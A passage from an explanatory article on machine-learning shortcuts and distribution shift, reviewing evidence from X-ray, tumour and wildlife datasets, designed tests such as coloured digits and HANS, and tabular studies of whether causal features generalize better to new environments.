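The second term keeps the total weight close to S. A strongly negative correlation means that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse on the selected examples. The table lists the largest subsets with a reported correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
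|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from a new collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife camera in a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

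All 1,800 X-ray models learned from four pooled collections and were tested on a fifth, MIMIC. Across these models, the correlation between accuracy on the training collections and accuracy on MIMIC was 0.86 over the whole test set, but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. For the wildlife camera images, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, which had a higher proportion of animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

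Several checks suggest that the subsets are not artifacts of the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified, so general difficulty doesn't explain the inverse pattern. That pattern was weaker but still present when the final check used models with different designs from those in the search. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in some patient characteristics, including the mix of sex and race and the frequency of a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs.

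The size of a subset can give the wrong impression, though. Suppose a more accurate model and a less accurate one take a test of 1,000 images:

| Images | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 90% | 60% |
| 700 | 75% | 75% |
| 70 | 40% | 50% |
| All 1,000 | 76.0% | 69.8% |
| All except the first 230 | 71.8% | 72.7% |

Leaving out the first 230 images reverses the ranking on the remaining 77%, although the model that is more accurate overall does worse on only 70 images. The same could happen with the X-rays. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Those models could have the lowest average accuracy on that group without doing worst on most of the patients in it. A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy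 falls, but gives little information about how far it falls.

Another possible cause is mislabelled test images, since a better model is more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found evidence against this explanation when they tested models that classify images from written descriptions, without training them on these datasets. The models' accuracy on the selected images rose with their accuracy on the training collections, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better models should have done worse on them. The researchers do not take this result as evidence that the models avoid shortcuts, because both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

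### Are harmful shortcuts rare?

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found these failures in whole test sets, not only in subsets picked out by a search. They retrained only the final layer of each of ten networks already trained on the tumour images, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they also trained final layers to rely on different features from one another.

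Teney and colleagues then plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, from all ten networks. The falling trend disappeared. These models had similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* reports the same pattern for these images. Teney and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because their models were not varied enough. They found such correlations, to different extents, in four of five other datasets, though one of these was the bird photographs, which Sagawa and colleagues built around a shortcut.

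Gender and occupation correlate in most real-world data, so a model can use gender to predict occupation and do well on average in dataset after dataset, while making more mistakes about people in occupations unusual for their gender. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use this example to answer a possible objection, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate across the datasets people use.

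A developer who wants the best average accuracy on a similar mix of examples should usually pick the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, and results from more than 31,000 models support that advice. But the advice fails for some datasets and for some groups within others, and the average doesn't show which. The failure rate also varies widely, from 6% of the sketches to possibly 77% of the X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that the positive correlation "is often" a result of aggregation, but they changed this to "can be" in the conference version, which fits the evidence better.

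### Tests that break a correlation by design

Tests that change a particular shortcut's correlation with the label from what it was in training give stronger evidence about whether a model relies on that shortcut. In these tests, someone has decided which feature should not matter, and comparing datasets does not provide that information.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced coloured digits whose labels depend on shape. They gave a quarter of the digits the wrong label, so a rule based on shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in a third, where the correlation is reversed. Researchers usually call these environments +90%, +80% and −90%.

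*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well when the correlation between colour and label in the held-out environment is +90% or +80%, and poorly when it is −90%. Adding a +70% environment left this gap large. Adding a −80% environment nearly closed it, because the models then had training data in which this correlation was negative. Without the −90% environment, holding out the others one at a time would not reveal that the models used colour.

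*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) calculates how badly a model could do in a new environment that is compatible with the training data. In an example with coloured digits, colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses colour could have an error close to 100% in a new environment. A classifier trained against such worst cases used the digit's shape and had an error of about 25%, the lowest possible. The calculation relies on a causal diagram in which the researcher specifies that colour's relation to the label may change.

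A test can also make the shortcut uninformative without reversing it. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) describes a task in which a network estimates how far a handwritten 2 has been rotated. Background colour is correlated with the angle in training, but the test has ten images for every combination of colour and degree. Errors were largest for combinations that were rare or absent in training. Researchers should report results on a balanced test separately for each combination, because a model that uses only the shortcut can still get half the answers right when there are two possible answers, as on HANS.

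A model that passes one of these tests may still use a shortcut that the designer did not think of. For example, if thick strokes went with certain labels in every environment, reversing the colours would not reveal that a model relied on stroke thickness. A model can also fail for reasons other than a shortcut, such as the unfamiliar grammar in HANS. A result for one model may not apply to others trained in the same way. Teney and colleagues cite an experiment in which BERT models that differed only in their random seeds had similar accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on HANS.

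Dataset designers can also create a new shortcut while removing an old one. Suppose 100 sentences contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions. If a designer deletes those 80 to stop models from linking "no" with contradiction, the word then perfectly predicts that a sentence is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend balancing such words across the labels instead.

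A tester can change only the suspected feature in an example and see whether the prediction changes. Several experiments described earlier did this by swapping X-ray markers, actors' names or objects in photographs. Edited examples can also be used for training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that turns a red 5 into a green 5 and requires the classifier to give both the same label. The classifier's average accuracy over the three environments of coloured digits was 68.5%.

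Counting the predictions that change when a shortcut is reversed can miss a model's reliance on that shortcut. Suppose a model gives the true feature a weight of 2.20 and the shortcut a weight of 1.39. When both point to the right answer, the total is 3.59 and the model is 97% confident. Reversing the shortcut lowers the total to 0.81 and the confidence to 69%, but the prediction stays the same. The same shortcut could decide the answer on an example where the true feature is faint, so the tester should compare confidence as well.

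An edit rarely changes only the feature it targets. Erasing a chest tube, for example, leaves a patch of artificial lung, which may itself change a model's prediction. Erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere provides a control, much like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped. The recolouring method learns its edits from the differences between training environments, so it would not remove a shortcut that looks the same in all of them.

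Collecting real examples in which the feature varies avoids the traces that editing leaves. To test whether a model relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, a hospital could collect X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment and X-rays of patients who have a tube for another reason. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the data without anyone planning a test.

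Such data usually differ in more than one way. A pandemic may change which patients come to hospital as well as how doctors treat them. Patients who do not yet have a tube may have smaller collapses, so a model's accuracy could drop because the collapses are harder to see rather than because the tube is missing. Comparing treated and untreated patients with collapses of similar size would reduce this problem. But a model that did equally well on both groups could still be using the technician's handwriting, unless the hospital had varied that too.

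## Whether causal features predict better on new data

A developer who knows how the labels arose could try to avoid shortcuts by giving the model only features that influence the label. If the relation between a label and its causes is the same everywhere, as the theory behind invariance training assumes, this model should transfer better than one that uses every feature. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks and found none where the model using only causal features transferred better.

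### Sixteen tasks with tabular data

The tasks use tables of facts, mostly about people, so researchers can look up what each feature means. The tasks include predicting income, voting, diabetes and hospital readmission. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some environments and tested them on another. For income, the test environment was New England, and for unemployment it was people without a high school diploma.

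They sorted the features using published research. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. The "arguably causal" group also included features that may affect the label, even if the label affects them too. For example, diet may affect whether someone develops diabetes, but people also often change what they eat after a diagnosis.

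| Group | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (17) | the four above, plus weight, diet, exercise, income and others |
| Anti-causal (6) | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance, recent cholesterol test |
| Other (2) | state, year of survey |

Models that used all features did best on all 16 tasks in both the training and the test environments, allowing for sampling error. On seven tasks, models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Models that used all features also lost significantly less accuracy between environments on seven tasks. Models that used only the causal features lost less accuracy only when predicting hospital deaths, where the models predicted the most common label.

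Part of the difference comes from how much information each model had. For hospital deaths, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal. The arguably causal group is a fairer comparison, but it can be almost the same as the full set (39 of 40 features for sepsis). *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared the three sets on eight of the tasks, using random settings for each method. The table shows average accuracy in the new environments.

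| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Accuracy clearly fell when only the features most confidently judged to be causes were kept. Removing only the features that were implausible as causes changed accuracy little, and whether it helped depended on the method.

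Methods that search for causes automatically did no better. Nastl and Hardt trained IRM, V-REx and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none beat standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause for only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence, returned causes for four of 14. One was weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although unemployment reduces the weeks worked.

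Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal group one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features on each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these feature sets did significantly better than the full set. The exception was predicting whether students at new schools would solve a problem in an online learning tool. Every subset that did better on this task left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so in this case models transferred better without a feature that affects the outcome.

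### Why causes can fail to transfer

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the features classed as causal did not have the stable relation to the label that the theory requires. They used measurements from Nastl and Hardt's appendix to see how much each feature's relation to the label changed between environments, for three tasks where causal features did especially badly. Some of the largest changes were in features classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. The relation hardly changed for many non-causal features, so a model with all the features had stable ones to use.

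Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the sorting was wrong or hidden causes had changed. A third possibility is that a recorded cause had changed. Under the theory, the label's relation to all its causes together is stable, but its relation to a single cause can change when another recorded cause does.

A hidden cause can make a non-causal feature useful. In the earlier wheat example, suppose the yield is rainfall plus fertilizer plus noise of variance 1, and nobody recorded the fertilizer. Fertilizer has a variance of 1 in the old and new regions, but its average is 2 units higher in the new one. A model that uses only rainfall has a mean squared error of 2 in the old region and 6 in the new one. Suppose the number of empty fertilizer sacks in the barn measures fertilizer with noise of variance 1. Adding this feature lowers the errors to 1.5 and 2.5, although the sacks have no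 effect on the yield.

Reddy and colleagues offer this explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. For the food stamps task, they suggest that a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives help. In simulations with a known hidden cause, adding features that carried information about that cause reduced the error. Their evidence that hidden causes shifted in the real tasks is weaker. They estimate how much information the environment gives about the label once the features are known, and on seven of eight tasks the estimate is above 1.8. Those estimates cannot be right, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit.

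Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial example to show when causal features win:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, a and b are fixed weights, and s controls how the other features relate to the label. Linear models were trained with s = 1. When s was also 1 in the test, the model with all the features did better than the model with only x. When s was −1 in the test, which reversed that relation, the model with only x did better.

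They tested only these two values, but the errors for values in between are easy to calculate. Suppose x and r are uncorrelated, the noise has variance 1, and the other features also contribute a variance of 1 to the label in training. With plenty of data, the mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² for the model with all features and 1 + s² for the model with only x.

| s in the test | All features | Only x |
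|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The model that uses only x predicts better once the other features' relation to the label falls below half its original strength, so the relation does not have to reverse.

This calculation does not depend on x being a cause. If x were a stable correlate and r a list of causes whose effects varied, the errors would be the same, and the model without the causes would have the lower error at low values of s. Causes with varying effects are common in social science. Nastl and Hardt give the example of small classes, which may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had a much smaller effect in California.

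### When a symptom is worth using

A symptom such as fever can be as stable a predictor of a disease as a cause is, and it can carry information that the causes do not. Beyond the likelihood given by risk factors, a symptom can show whether a particular patient has the disease.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model of skin cancer. The label is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms is the label plus its own noise. Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. In a new population, both causes and the first symptom shift upwards by t, while the second symptom keeps the same relation to the label. The table gives the mean squared error in the new population for models trained on the old one.

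| Features used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The model that uses all the features predicts best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, the model that uses both causes and the stable symptom predicts best. The model that uses only the two causes is never the best of the four. A model with one cause does badly because the cause it lacks has shifted, as fertilizer did in the wheat example.

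*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two rules that medical researchers have proposed for choosing features by their causal role. One is to use only causes of the outcome. The other is to use the outcome's Markov blanket, a set of features chosen so that, once they are known, the other features add no information about the outcome. In the skin cancer example, the Markov blanket contains all four features, including the symptom that shifts. Neither rule selects the best set when t is large.

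A developer also cannot tell from the training data alone which symptom will stay stable. If two training populations differ only in the first cause, every set of features that includes this cause passes a test of invariance. Invariant causal prediction returns only the first cause, and predicting from that cause alone gives the largest errors in the table. Kostin and colleagues find that IRM, V-REx and Group DRO end up with the model that uses all four features.

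### Choosing features with a few new examples

Labelled examples from the new population can help to settle the choice. Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure for linear regression:

1. List the sets of features that might be stable, add the full set, and train a model on each using the old data.
2. Train another model on half of the new examples. Discard the models from step 1 whose predictions differ too much from this one's. If none remain, use the model trained on the new examples.
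3. Combine the remaining models using the other half of the new examples, and discard any that differ too much from the combination. Repeat until the list stops changing or no model passes, then use the combination or the model closest to it.

The number of new examples needed to choose between two models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new population. In the skin cancer example, the full model's error exceeds that of the best stable set by 0.83 when t is 3 and by 0.083 when t is 1.5. The smaller shift therefore requires about ten times as many examples. Kostin and colleagues prove that with far fewer than 1/Δ examples, no method can reliably match the better model, though a wrong choice also adds less error when Δ is small.

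Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of feature subsets in step 1. In simulations with four new examples, longer lists gave larger errors when the shift was moderate. With eight examples, the differences were smaller. When the shift was large, the procedure matched the error of the best stable set even when it started from every possible subset of features. The proofs assume plenty of old data and more new examples than features.

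With real data, the invariance test may not narrow down the candidate feature sets. In an experiment on gene activity, no set passed the test, so Kostin and colleagues started from all 512 subsets of the nine available genes. That experiment tests their method for choosing between models but does not show that causal knowledge helps.

### Average accuracy, worst cases and interventions

Nastl and Hardt's advice to use all the features is well supported for average accuracy in environments like those in the 16 tasks. Machlanski and colleagues explain the result but don't dispute it. Nastl and Hardt suggest that environments may often be reweighted versions of one another. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier on all the features is the same in each. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only when the anti-causal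 features alone shifted, and shifted a lot.

The case for causal features is stronger when the goal is to limit the worst-case error. No model has a lower worst-case error than the best model based on the causes if the data include every cause, the way the causes produce the label stays fixed, and all other features can shift by any amount. In the skin cancer example, the error with all four features grows without limit as t increases, while the error with both causes stays at 1. If a developer knows that one symptom cannot shift, adding it to the two causes lowers the worst-case error to 0.5.

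Nastl and Hardt's experiments provide little evidence about this goal, because each task had one fixed test set. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports a result consistent with the distinction. Its method, designed to separate causal from anti-causal mechanisms, was only competitive with other methods on average accuracy across environments, but had the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

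A model can be accurate on new datasets and still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. Nastl and Hardt describe a project from the 1990s that used records from 78 hospitals to find pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors might safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk could be accurate at every hospital with this policy, but sending those patients home would remove the care that lowered their death rate.

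Restricting that model to causal features would not fix it, because asthma did affect survival, through the treatment it led to. The doctors needed to estimate each patient's risk if treated at home, which requires either data on similar patients treated at home or assumptions about the effect of intensive care. Nastl and Hardt caution that their results should not discourage anyone from using causal inference for such questions.
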